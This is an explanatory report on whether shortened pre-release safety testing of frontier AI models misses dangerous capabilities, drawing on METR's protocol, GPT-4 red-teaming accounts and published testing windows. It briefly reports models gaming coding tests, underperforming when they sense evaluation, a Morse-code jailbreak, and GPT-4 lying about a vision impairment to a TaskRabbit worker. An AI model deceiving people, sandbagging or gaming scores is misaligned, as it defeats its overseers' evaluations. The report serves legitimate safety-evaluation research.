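# Can Fast Pre-Release Testing Miss Dangerous Capabilities?

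## Pre-release testing and the time it takes

Before the public can use a new AI model, pre-release testing assesses whether the model could contribute to severe harm. The developer's staff do much of this testing, and outside evaluators do some. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that outsiders have mostly worked through a programming interface, without seeing the company's internal systems. The developer reports the results in a system card, a document published with the model. The testing window is the period in which evaluators have access to a model before a decision about it. This window has shrunk from months for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, to weeks or days for many later models.

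Testers mainly search for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping to make a biological weapon. Twelve AI companies have published frameworks that tie such abilities to precautions. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe the ideal as an if-then rule under which a company must have certain protections in place or pause if a test result reaches a set threshold. They found the actual commitments much looser, with phrases like "may consider" attached to steps as important as pausing development. The threshold also has to be set before the test, and *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) warns against leaving experts to debate it during the evaluation.

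### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. An evaluator might give the model a program with a security flaw and the tools a hacker would use, then check whether the model produces a working attack.

Propensity is how often a model behaves in a certain way unprompted, given the chance. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda that Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other scientists drew up around a conference that April, describes an AI system that looked for weaknesses in how its programming work was scored and passed the tests without solving the problems. The system's ability to do this is a capability, and its propensity is how often it would do so unprompted.

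Safeguards are measures, such as trained refusals and filters on inputs and outputs, that stop a model from helping with harm. The same agenda mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions to people who asked in Morse code. Evaluators often look for such gaps by red-teaming, in which people or programs try in open-ended ways to make a model do something harmful or unwanted.

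The three properties need separate tests, but each can distort the measurement of another. A model that refuses to write an attack scores zero on a hacking test whether or not it could have written one. Evaluators therefore often ask for a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, want developers to publish results from before and after they add safeguards. Propensity can also distort results, because a model may recognise that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently or underperform on purpose. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that during one stage of training of OpenAI's o3 model, the share of cases in which it put this awareness into words rose from 2% to over 20%.

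### How an evaluation proceeds

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, published the fullest public description of the procedure in March 2024 (METR, 2024). It is a set of guidelines for elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, extra training or more computing power. The guidelines cover tasks that a model carries out on a computer by itself. METR called them informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation, so they are better evidence of how the work is organised than of how long it takes.

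Evaluators do some of the work before they have the model, deciding how harm could come about and choosing tasks that stand in for it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls these proxy tasks. They range from multiple-choice questions to trials that measure how far a person gets with the model's help. METR divides its tasks into a practice set, on which testers may experiment freely, and a test set that they hold back.

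The developer then gives the testers access to a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from some point in its training. The testers connect it to an agent scaffold, software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps so it can carry out tasks. METR's minimum is a scaffold that gives the model room to reason in writing, a command line, and a way to manage tasks too long for it to take in at once.

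First runs on the practice tasks produce a pile of failures, and somebody has to read the transcripts to learn why they happened. METR sorts the causes into "spurious", "real" and "tradeoff":

- Spurious failures have an easy fix and say little about ability. The scaffold cuts off the end of the instructions, or the model hands in an unchecked answer with most of its budget unspent. A run can also fail because the model was busy and the task timed out in the queue.
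- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept.
- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on one task and may hurt on another. An agent that checks every step with great care can run out of budget before it finishes.

Testers repair what they can and rerun the practice tasks. In METR's scheme, they may stop once they have dealt with every spurious failure and all the major kinds of failure. If new kinds keep appearing after they have dealt with the five most important, those five are enough, along with the spurious failures. This loop separates an evaluation from a benchmark. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), a podcast interview with METR's founder, Barnes describes a benchmark as usually just a data set and METR's tests as something closer to a protocol.

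The team turns to the test set only after this. It still corrects spurious failures there, but leaves real ones uncorrected. Results can differ widely between identical runs, so one pass may be inconclusive. In its companion protocol, METR (2024) gives the example of a developer that wants to be 95% confident that a model is below a threshold. If the confidence interval after one pass includes the threshold, the developer must either keep rerunning all the tasks until the whole interval is below the threshold or treat the model as above it.

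METR's protocol converts these results into a single score that can inform a decision. It groups tasks into levels, with level 0 for tasks that take a person one to four minutes and each further level four times as long. L is the sum of the average success rates at each level, and the score in hours is H = 4^L / 60. A model that succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the first five levels, and on none above, has L = 3.34 and H of about 1.7 hours. This score was an early form of the time horizon, which now means the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. Because the score grows exponentially with L, a bug in the set-up that lowered the success rate at a single level by 50 percentage points would halve it.

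The last step is the decision. Under METR's protocol, the developer adjusts the score upward for what further elicitation or training might add, then compares it with the threshold. The decision may concern public release, further training, or internal deployment, which is the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems. Internal deployment often begins before release.

METR designed the protocol aiming for a small team to be able to complete it in around a month with a budget of a few million dollars. In its *autonomy evals guide*, METR hopes that a team already set up and experienced at such work can finish the elicitation within a month.

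### Which steps can overlap

The table lists the steps of one evaluation in order. Much of this work can still happen in parallel, because teams studying different dangers, such as hacking and biology, can go through the steps at the same time.

| Step | What can happen in parallel | What it has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tasks and thresholds | All of it, during the model's training | Nothing |
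| Access to a checkpoint | Tests of early checkpoints while training goes on | A saved version of the model |
| Setting up tasks and scaffold | Most of it, with an older model as a stand-in | The checkpoint, for the final fitting |
| First runs | Many tasks at once | A working set-up |
| Reading failures | Several readers can share the transcripts | The first runs |
| Fixing and rerunning | Repairs to unrelated faults | A diagnosis, then the repair |
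| Test-set runs | Many runs at once | The end of the practice loop |
| Analysis | Scoring, as results arrive | Enough runs for a firm result |
| Decision | Nothing | The analysis |

The loop of reading, fixing and rerunning is the hardest part to speed up, because one fault can hide another. For example, an agent that never received its full instructions will not get far enough to reveal that its web browser is broken. Extra staff can shorten each round, but the rounds still have to happen one after another.

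Testing early checkpoints is of limited help because the model keeps changing. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that a model may change a good deal in the last 20 business days before release. A test that starts early enough to avoid rushing may therefore examine a model rather different from the one released.

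### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A model that breaks into a test server can do at least that much. Testers can still be misled, because the model may have memorised a published solution or made a lucky guess, and a test task is only a stand-in for the real thing. But a success that testers can reproduce is strong evidence of the capability.

A failure is much weaker evidence than a success, because it shows only that the model did not succeed with these prompts and tools in this number of attempts. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark of software attacks on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw. When another project put the same model in a new scaffold, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% in several. The first result was an example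 of under-elicitation, in which a model scores below what it could achieve with more elicitation. The example shows how large the gap can be, but not how many days of work separated the two results.

A decision to release a model usually needs an upper bound on the model's capabilities. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) observes that developers have so far rested their safety arguments mainly on inability, the claim that a model could not cause catastrophic harm even if nobody tried to stop it. The tests used to support this claim, however, supply lower bounds.

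Barnett and Thiergart argue that no amount of testing can close this gap with current methods, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached its limit. More training, a better scaffold or a new way of using the model might always let it succeed at a task it had failed. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) notes that even fine-tuning, in which testers train the model further for the task, can fail to bring out a latent capability.

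A looser standard may be enough for some decisions. For human misuse, Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers need only find whatever attackers could find, though they think current evaluations fall short of that too. METR uses a similar criterion, which is whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve on the result. Bowen and colleagues recommend treating every result as a lower bound and leaving a conservative margin above it. How wide that margin should be depends on how hard the testers tried, which depends partly on how much time they had.

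*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a way to calculate how much a clean test result should lower the odds that a model is risky. If a procedure brings out harmful behaviour 90% of the time in a model of elevated risk and 10% of the time in an acceptable one, finding nothing reduces those odds to (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1), or one ninth, of what they were. If a hurried version succeeded only 50% of the time on the risky model, with the 10% rate unchanged, the same result would leave the odds at 0.5 / 0.9, or more than half, of what they were. The percentages are only illustrations, but in general a clean result is stronger evidence when the procedure is better at telling the two kinds of model apart. A rushed test that finds nothing looks the same on paper as a thorough one that finds nothing.

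### What "less time" can mean

A shorter test can mean fewer calendar days, fewer staff hours, less computing or fewer attempts, and reducing one does not always reduce the others. Ten people working for one week put in the same hours as two people working for five. The larger team can read more transcripts in a day, but the smaller one has five times as many days to run tests overnight, look at what went wrong and try again.

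Testers can run short of computing even in a long testing window, for example if the developer limits how fast outsiders may query the model. The amount of computing limits how long an agent can keep working on a task, and METR recommends a computing budget of at least twice what a person's labour on the same task would cost. The number of attempts also matters. In the GPT-4 Turbo case, letting the model try more than once raised the result from 71% to 100%, and repeating attempts takes hardly any extra human work.

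Arguments about testing periods often don't separate the length of the period from the hours of expert work. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues judge that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they lack the time to design new methods, build a scaffold suited to the model or rerun failed tests. Their comparison assumes the same number of staff for every period, so a longer period always means more expert hours. Their judgement is plausible for a team of fixed size, but it doesn't establish whether a larger team could do the same work in fewer days.

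Deeper access to a model can make up for part of a shortage of testing time. Charnock and colleagues mention log-probabilities, which are the model's estimates of how likely each possible next word is. With these, evaluators can reach a firm statistical result from fewer samples. But they typically need more time to make use of deeper access, the paper adds, which limits how much time it can save.

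### The question in exact terms

The effect of shortening the testing window is the drop in the chance of finding a given capability, for the same model and the same testers. Let D(w) be the chance that a team finds the capability within a window w, if the model has it. The drop is then D for the longer window minus D for the shorter one.

The answer will vary with the capability. If a model can explain a known attack in reply to a plain question, D is close to 1 on the first day, and another month of testing adds almost nothing. If it can carry out the attack only with a scaffold that takes three weeks to build, D may stay near zero until the scaffold is ready. The effect of a shorter testing window also depends on how likely the model is to have the capability. If that chance is 20% and a shorter window lowers D from 90% to 70%, the chance that the model has the capability and testers miss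 it rises from 2% to 6%.

Pre-release testing can miss problems for reasons other than haste. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names reliance on outdated information as a problem that may appear only in real-world use, and a longer wait before release would not necessarily expose it.

In a direct test of whether short testing periods miss dangerous capabilities, matched teams would receive the same model checkpoint for different lengths of time, such as one, three or ten weeks. A much longer effort would then establish what the model could do. Most of the available evidence is less direct. It includes testers' accounts of what they had no time to finish, experiments that vary effort or computing power rather than calendar time, and discoveries made after release, when far more people had tried the model and had better tools.

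## What people who tested GPT-4 reported

In the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), Cristina Criddle reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. A person who had tested GPT-4 told her that testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. A few days of testing might therefore miss similar capabilities in a newer model.

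### The two-month claim

*Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) transcribes the print version of the story, which appeared on 12 April 2025. Eight people "familiar with OpenAI's testing processes" told Criddle that the tests had become less thorough. She does not say how many of the eight worked for OpenAI. She reports that both staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate new models, and that some testers had less than a week for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release. The testing period for GPT-4 was six months, according to "people familiar with the matter".

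The two-month claim has fewer sources than the rest of the story. Criddle attributes it to "one person who had tested GPT-4". She doesn't name the capabilities or say which version of the model the testers had, what tools they gave it, or when the two months began. The same person told her that OpenAI was "just not prioritising public safety at all".

Other outlets have altered or omitted the claim. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* still attributes it to one source but drops the words "some" and "only" and changes six months to "up to six months". The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* omits the claim and gives only the contrast between six months and days. A reader who sees the claim in a summary that also mentions eight people could easily attribute it to all of them, which Criddle's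 wording doesn't support.

### What the six months contained

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test it that month. More than 50 eventually took part, from fields including chemistry, biorisk, cybersecurity and nuclear risk. OpenAI released GPT-4 publicly in mid-March 2023, about seven months after recruiting began.

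OpenAI says it spent six months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before the launch, and had tested some earlier checkpoints before that. Much of this work went into changing the model. Fortune (2023) described the period as six months of fine-tuning for safety and ease of use. Outside experts tested a version, OpenAI used their findings to retrain the model and improve its filters, and experts then tested again. The six months therefore covered both development and testing, rather than a team's examination of one finished model.

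Most testers worked for a small part of the testing period. Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI's red team*, interviewed more than a dozen of them for the Financial Times and reported that each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months. Lauren Kahn, who studies military uses of AI, said she spent about 10 hours in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023). At that rate, a tester could have spent only a few hours with the model by the two-month mark.

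The main exception was Nathan Labenz, co-founder of the video company Waymark. In his November 2023 essay *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, he says he tested GPT-4 for 80 hours a week for two months, or roughly 700 hours. If 50 experts worked 10 to 40 hours each, they would have worked 500 to 2,000 hours in total, so Labenz may have done a large share of all the outside testing.

He was unimpressed by the rest of the effort. He counted about 30 participants, only half of them engaged, and says OpenAI gave them little direction. His count is lower than OpenAI's, perhaps because he left at the end of October 2022 and others joined later. He also says that people repeatedly underestimated the model because their prompts kept it from reasoning step by step. His account implies that a better prompt would fix this under-elicitation, and a tester can write one in minutes if somebody explains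 the problem.

### What the testers found

Nathan Labenz got access to GPT-4 in late August 2022, as a customer OpenAI had invited to preview its next model. He described the experience two weeks after GPT-4's release in the podcast *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*. The version he tested handled only text and could take in about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time, or some 45 minutes of conversation. Within two days, he told OpenAI that the model's importance could hardly be overstated.

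The early version also had almost no safeguards. It would answer a question about how to kill as many people as possible and keep discussing the answer for ten rounds. When Labenz played a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. Labenz needed no special elicitation to uncover this willingness. He later put the question about mass killing to Copilot, an older programming assistant, which also answered but offered nothing of practical use. The difference was in capability, since he judged that GPT-4's answers had begun to be "legitimately useful".

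Labenz then built a simple agent scaffold that let the model write and run code, split a goal into parts and hand each part to another copy of itself. He dates this to around the death of Queen Elizabeth II on 8 September 2022, about two weeks after he gained access. The model understood the setup at once but got details wrong. When asked whether the Queen was still alive, it found a news page and searched the headline for a phrase such as "Queen Elizabeth dies". The exact words were missing, so it concluded that she was alive, and its own checking step approved the answer. Labenz tried warning the model about its overconfidence, which helped somewhat, but he eventually gave up. A better scaffold might have fixed the fault, so his result is only a lower bound on what the model could do.

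The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation group later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and acquire resources without human help. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview, Barnes describes an early form of the loop in METR's guidelines, in which her team gave the model slightly different tools when it failed. The team had no good way to connect the model to the internet, so a person acted as its web browser and followed its commands. ARC also could not fine-tune the model, so people sometimes corrected its invented facts by hand or picked the best of several actions it proposed.

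ARC found the model ineffective at the full task. It could do some parts, and in one trial it claimed to have a vision impairment to persuade a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to help it with a test meant to block robots. Barnes said that her team had not found ways to make models improve "all that much" on the tasks that mattered to it. So for this one capability, further elicitation of the kind ARC could do seems to have helped only modestly. But OpenAI called the experiments preliminary and wrote that ARC would need the final version, and its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reach a reliable judgement, and ARC had neither during the long testing period.

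Other experts tested GPT-4 on weapons and hacking. They found that it could save several hours of research into unconventional weapons compared with a search engine, and that it could identify mutations that alter how readily a microbe causes disease. Its longer answers were often vague or wrong. In cybersecurity, it could explain some flaws in short programs but was poor at building working attacks. Kahn, who mostly used a version without safety training, told Murgia that she had not expected such a detailed guide to attacking military systems. The system card doesn't say when in the programme testers made these findings.

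### The chemist's tools

Andrew White, a professor of chemical engineering, told Murgia that GPT-4 had helped him come up with a compound that might work as a chemical weapon. He used plug-ins that gave the model scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and it then found a place that could make the compound. The University of Rochester's *Large language models could be the catalyst for a new era of chemistry* (2023) says that White had used early versions of GPT-4 since September 2022.

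This seems to conflict with the system card, in which OpenAI reports that red-teamers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. Different definitions of engineering a substance may explain part of the discrepancy, and the tools may explain more. The system card also describes a tester who linked GPT-4 to a literature search, a molecule database, a web search, a synthesis planner and a program that checked whether a chemical was for sale. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the system found similar compounds that were for sale. OpenAI doesn't name the tester, and it notes that the same steps could find alternatives to dangerous compounds.

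White's later research supports this. Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023), including White, wrote that language models struggle with chemistry problems and lack access to outside sources of knowledge. To address this, they connected a model to 13 expert-designed tools, creating an agent called ChemCrow. A tester who only typed questions into GPT-4 could therefore have tested it for a long time without seeing what White saw.

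### A timeline

The table sets the dated accounts in order. Gaps in it are gaps in what OpenAI and the testers have published.

| Date | Who | Version and tools | Event or finding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | OpenAI | Newly trained GPT-4 | Safety work and recruitment of outside experts begin | OpenAI |
| Late August 2022 | Labenz | Early version, text only, 8,000 tokens | Great strength plain within two days | Labenz and Torenberg |
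| From September 2022 | White | Early versions; tools added at an unknown date | Possible chemical weapon, found at an unknown date | University of Rochester; Murgia |
| About 8 September 2022 | Labenz | Early version with a home-made scaffold | Model delegates to copies of itself but fails on details | Labenz and Torenberg |
| Under way by October 2022 | ARC | Several early versions with a scaffold; no fine-tuning | Ineffective at copying itself and gaining resources | OpenAI; Labenz and Torenberg |
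| By the end of October 2022 | Labenz | A "-safety" version meant to refuse harmful requests | Fails on the question about mass killing | Labenz |
| 10 March 2023 | OpenAI staff | GPT-4-launch, the version for release | Internal adversarial testing | OpenAI |
| 14 March 2023 | The public | GPT-4-launch | Release | |

The date for ARC is an inference. Labenz says he worked with ARC briefly during his own testing but arrived too late to join its project properly, so the project must have begun before he left.

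The only troubling result that a public account places near October 2022, two months after August, is the failure of the "-safety" version. That was a failure of safeguards, since Labenz had known for weeks that the model could answer the question. The anonymous tester may have meant something quite different. Still, people often use "dangerous capability" loosely, and the tester could have been remembering a shock that autumn at what the model agreed to do rather than what it could do.

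### Why a capability might surface late

The two-month claim would be most worrying if the cause was slow elicitation, meaning that the model had the ability in August but competent people who were already looking for it needed two months of trial and error to bring it out. ARC's cycle of failure, repair and retrial shows how that could happen, as does Labenz's unfinished agent. Labenz's other experiences suggest otherwise, because he was testing full time and saw the model's general strength and its readiness to help with violence within days or weeks.

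The model may also have improved. OpenAI gave its experts several versions over the period, and it says the final one had a longer context and, in some cases, better problem-solving than those ARC tested. But Labenz described the model OpenAI held back for six months as "no less powerful" than the one it released. OpenAI's account is more reliable because OpenAI could compare the versions directly. If an October checkpoint could do something the August one could not, no amount of testing in August would have revealed it.

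Kahn and other security testers, however, found the model's responses considerably safer as time went on. The safety training behind this change would have made dangerous abilities harder to see in later versions, unless the tester also had a version without it.

New tools could also have led to a late discovery. White's case shows how much they could change the result, though he has not said publicly when he connected them to GPT-4. If he spent weeks building them, the delay was part of the work of elicitation. If he connected existing software in an afternoon and happened to do it in October, a better-prepared team could have had the same result in the first week.

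Some problems may also have been found late because nobody had looked for them earlier. OpenAI describes its red-teaming as an iterative process. It began by guessing which areas were most dangerous, tested those and adjusted as it went, so some risks would have been tested later than others. Experts also joined at different times. Labenz moved from the customer preview to the red team only after asking OpenAI what it was doing about safety. If a virologist joined in the eighth week and found a problem within an hour, that problem would still have been discovered "two months into testing".

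These explanations have different consequences for a short testing window. Recruiting experts and preparing tools before the model is ready can prevent a late start. If the checkpoint improved, testers need to test the improved version, which might take only days. Only slow elicitation, including the slow building of new tools, implies that the testers needed months.

The published accounts show that the versions changed, that tools mattered in chemistry, and that some alarming behaviour took almost no time to find. They cannot show which explanation applies to the anonymous tester's discovery, because nobody has said what the discovery was. OpenAI could probably find out by running the prompts and tools that worked in the autumn on the August checkpoint. If they worked there too, an improved model was not the cause. The company's records of who had tried what, and when, might then show whether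 elicitation was slow or started late.

### How far to trust the recollection

The anonymous tester spoke to Criddle roughly two and a half years after the autumn of 2022. A team is more likely to remember a discovery that upset its settled view of a model than the many it made in the first two weeks, and a worried tester is more likely to mention that discovery to a journalist writing about shorter tests. The tester was also critical of OpenAI. The claim could still be true, but for these reasons it is a poor guide to how long discoveries usually took.

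The claim would be unsurprising even if it were exactly right. If testers made discoveries at a steady rate over six months, a third would come in the first two months and the other two thirds later. The claim's importance depends on whether the late discoveries were as serious as the early ones, and Criddle's source gives no hint of that. Any calculation that treats two months as the time needed to detect a dangerous capability is uncertain for the same reason.

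OpenAI removed Labenz from the red team after learning that he had discussed the model with people outside the company, including a board member, and this may colour his view of the project. But he spoke publicly within five months of finishing, had looked back at his messages from the time, and gave OpenAI a good deal of credit for waiting before the release. His dates and descriptions are specific enough to check against OpenAI's account, unlike the two-month claim.

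### OpenAI's reply and the complaint about checkpoints

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had shortened its evaluations by making them more efficient, partly through automated tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". The company also said it tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. When Obsolete, a publication that covers the AI industry, asked about the newspaper's story the following week, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks.

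Automation could well save time on tests that a company already knows how to run. It is less clear that it would help uncover capabilities nobody had planned to test for, and Heidecke gave no figures showing how much of the old process the new one kept.

Criddle's sources also complained about OpenAI's fine-tuning tests. OpenAI had promised to fine-tune models for specific misuse, for example by training one on virology data to see how much help it could then give. According to the story, it had done this only in a limited way, with an older and weaker model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that skipping such tests could lead companies to underestimate the worst risks. OpenAI answered that there was no agreed recipe for fine-tuning and that it was confident in its methods. Collecting specialist data and retraining a model takes time and money, so a company on a tight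 schedule would tend to skip this step. ARC's tests of GPT-4 had also left it out.

The testers also objected that OpenAI ran safety tests on earlier checkpoints and then kept improving the model before release. A former member of its technical staff called this "bad practice". OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the models it launched. Zvi Mowshowitz had already made the same objection to the safety results for o1, an earlier reasoning model, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. Early access is still useful, and OpenAI's account of its external testing lists early checkpoints among the things it provides to support outside evaluators. For o3, though, there was little time to check how much the model had changed since the earlier checkpoints. OpenAI (2025) published its system card on 16 April, five days after the Financial Times story went online.

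The same objection applies to GPT-4. ARC never had the final version before release, and the only dated test of GPT-4-launch in the system card took place four days before the public could use it, although OpenAI had tested similar versions in the preceding weeks. The six months reported for GPT-4 and the few days reported for o3 therefore measure different things. The first figure covers a long programme of testing and retraining, and the second is how long some testers had access to a nearly finished model. OpenAI may have tested o3 much less than GPT-4, as Criddle's sources believed, but those two figures alone cannot show how much less.

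## How long outside evaluators have had, and what they could not establish

GPT-4's testing was spread over several months. Outside evaluators have since reported their testing periods much more exactly. For models released from September 2024 on, most of the published periods are between three working days and four weeks. Some evaluators wrote afterwards that they could not put an upper limit on what a model could do, and one declined to give a formal assessment. These are named organisations describing their own work, so their statements are better evidence than the anonymous recollection about GPT-4.

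### Documented testing windows

According to OpenAI (2024), METR had six days to test o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, after eight days with a preliminary version. It received the preliminary version on 26 August 2024 and o1-preview itself on 3 September, and it tested until 9 September. OpenAI released o1-preview three days later.

Most of the later figures come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, which quotes system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so figures found only there are less certain. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The last entry is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) evaluated without stating how long it had access.

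Two of the evaluators are government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). SecureBio works on biosecurity, and Apollo Research studies whether AI systems deceive the people overseeing them.

| Model | Date | Evaluator | Stated period | What the period covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Access, after 8 days with a preliminary version | OpenAI |
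| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | One week | Most of the work | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Access to an earlier checkpoint | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" | The work | miclchen |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | The work; access began four weeks before release | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week | The evaluation | miclchen |
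| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | The evaluation | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | Testing | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Testing | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week | The testing window | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Apollo Research | Not stated | First access came 12 days before release | Anthropic |
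| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Tests of two checkpoints | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | METR | Not stated | | METR |

METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from six days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The four weeks of access to GPT-5 match the 20 business days that a European code of practice treats as appropriate for most tests, and every other stated period is shorter.

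The table ends in June 2026, so it leaves out the newest models. It is also a biased sample, because miclchen included only models with a stated or approximate testing period. Many other models had outside tests of undisclosed length. Those tests could be longer or shorter than the ones in the table, since a company might publicise a generous period and an evaluator might complain about a short one.

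### Access time and working time

An evaluator with seven days of access to a model has fewer than seven days to test it. METR had o1-preview from a Tuesday to the following Monday, at most five working days. The UK institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a Monday, and Anthropic released it the next Monday. According to miclchen, Anthropic described the arrangement as "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround".

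METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before release. miclchen dates the first checkpoint to 10 July, preliminary results to 1 August and the release to 7 August, which leaves about three weeks between the first checkpoint and preliminary results. Evaluators have to share results some days before release if the developer is to act on them. In the o3 entry, OpenAI's 15 days and METR's three weeks are consistent, since 15 working days are three weeks.

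Evaluators also spend some of their time getting the model to run properly. When METR tested o1-preview, slow responses from OpenAI's API made one of its comparisons imprecise. Evaluators may also receive a new checkpoint partway through testing, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4.6, and then have to decide whether to repeat their earlier work.

Evaluators may also choose to spend little time on a model. METR spent roughly one workday on elicitation for each of several DeepSeek and Qwen models, even though anyone can download them and its access had no deadline. METR acknowledged that other agent scaffolds might have brought out much more capability. Limited elicitation can therefore result from an evaluator's staffing and its view of which models deserve the effort, as well as from a short testing window.

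Developers' own staff also run short of time. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, it left out 3 of them, citing infrastructure and timing constraints. Its staff also used the model to debug the software that was testing it. Anthropic did not think this was a significant risk for Opus 4.6, but warned that teams on tight schedules may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

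The time allowed within a test can also affect the result. In one of Anthropic's trials, PhD-level experts used a model to write a virology laboratory protocol. Those with Claude Opus 4.5 had four days and made 5.6 critical errors on average. Those with the newer Opus 4.6 had three days and averaged 6.6, and those with the older Opus 4 had two days and averaged 8.4. Anthropic acknowledged that the different time limits may explain some of the differences. Opus 4.6 may have looked less helpful than Opus 4.5 partly because its users had one day less, but the results cannot separate the effect of time from the effect of the model.

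### o1-preview

METR tested o1-preview as an agent on a set of multi-step computer tasks. With a simple scaffold, o1-preview did worse than models already public. According to OpenAI, it struggled to use tools and respond to feedback from its environment. But it seemed better than public models at writing code in one step, making sensible plans and suggesting corrections.

METR then adapted the scaffold to those strengths by having o1-preview advise other models and having the agent choose among several options at each step. The resulting agent performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model on these tasks. The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models, which suggests that the simple scaffold had been a poor fit for o1-preview in particular. The improvement took METR's staff only a few days of work.

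METR still could not confidently set an upper bound on what o1-preview could do. The model had shown strong reasoning and planning, and a small amount of work on the scaffold had raised its scores substantially. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and METR judged that only a small proportion reflected fundamental limits of the model. It also expected more computing per task, or a little fine-tuning, to raise the results further.

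Many failures still looked fixable after METR's repairs, and nobody could tell from the results how much further repairs would have added. If several more rounds had added little, METR could have argued that most of the easy gains were gone, which would have made an upper bound easier to defend. More time would have helped, provided METR had the staff to use it.

The findings do not show that o1-preview had a dangerous capability that METR missed. The adapted agent only matched a model that was already public. It made meaningful progress on two of seven difficult AI research tasks, where it performed somewhat worse than the best public model.

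OpenAI's own hacking tests show how much results can depend on which version of a model is tested. A near-final version of o1-preview solved 26.7% of high-school-level challenges and 2.5% of professional ones within 12 attempts, while the final version solved 43.0% and 7.3%. Even a careful outside team would have underestimated the released model's hacking ability if it had tested only the near-final version. OpenAI still judged that o1-preview did not meet its threshold for medium risk in cybersecurity.

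### o1

METR next did a preliminary evaluation of o1, using a checkpoint earlier than the released version. It classed about 70% of the observed failures as spurious, but it used that label broadly. In its experience with previous models, only about half of such failures could be fixed with little effort. If the same proportion held for o1, small fixes would have removed about a third of all its failures, which is still a large improvement on a test meant to measure the model's limits.

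The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes, which have since changed their names, jointly tested a pre-release version of o1. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe the period of access only as "limited". The model had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so they changed their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. They worked in a loop much like METR's, running the full tests twice and making more repairs in between.

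With the repaired agent, o1 solved 45% of the Cybench challenges within ten attempts, against 35% for the best comparison model. On the UK institute's own hacking tasks, o1 solved 79% of those at the level of a technical non-expert, against 90% for the best comparison model, and both solved 46% at the next level up. Remaining tool problems might explain why o1 fell behind on the easier tasks, but the institutes did not establish this. Their results are for the repaired agent, so they don't show how much the repairs improved its performance.

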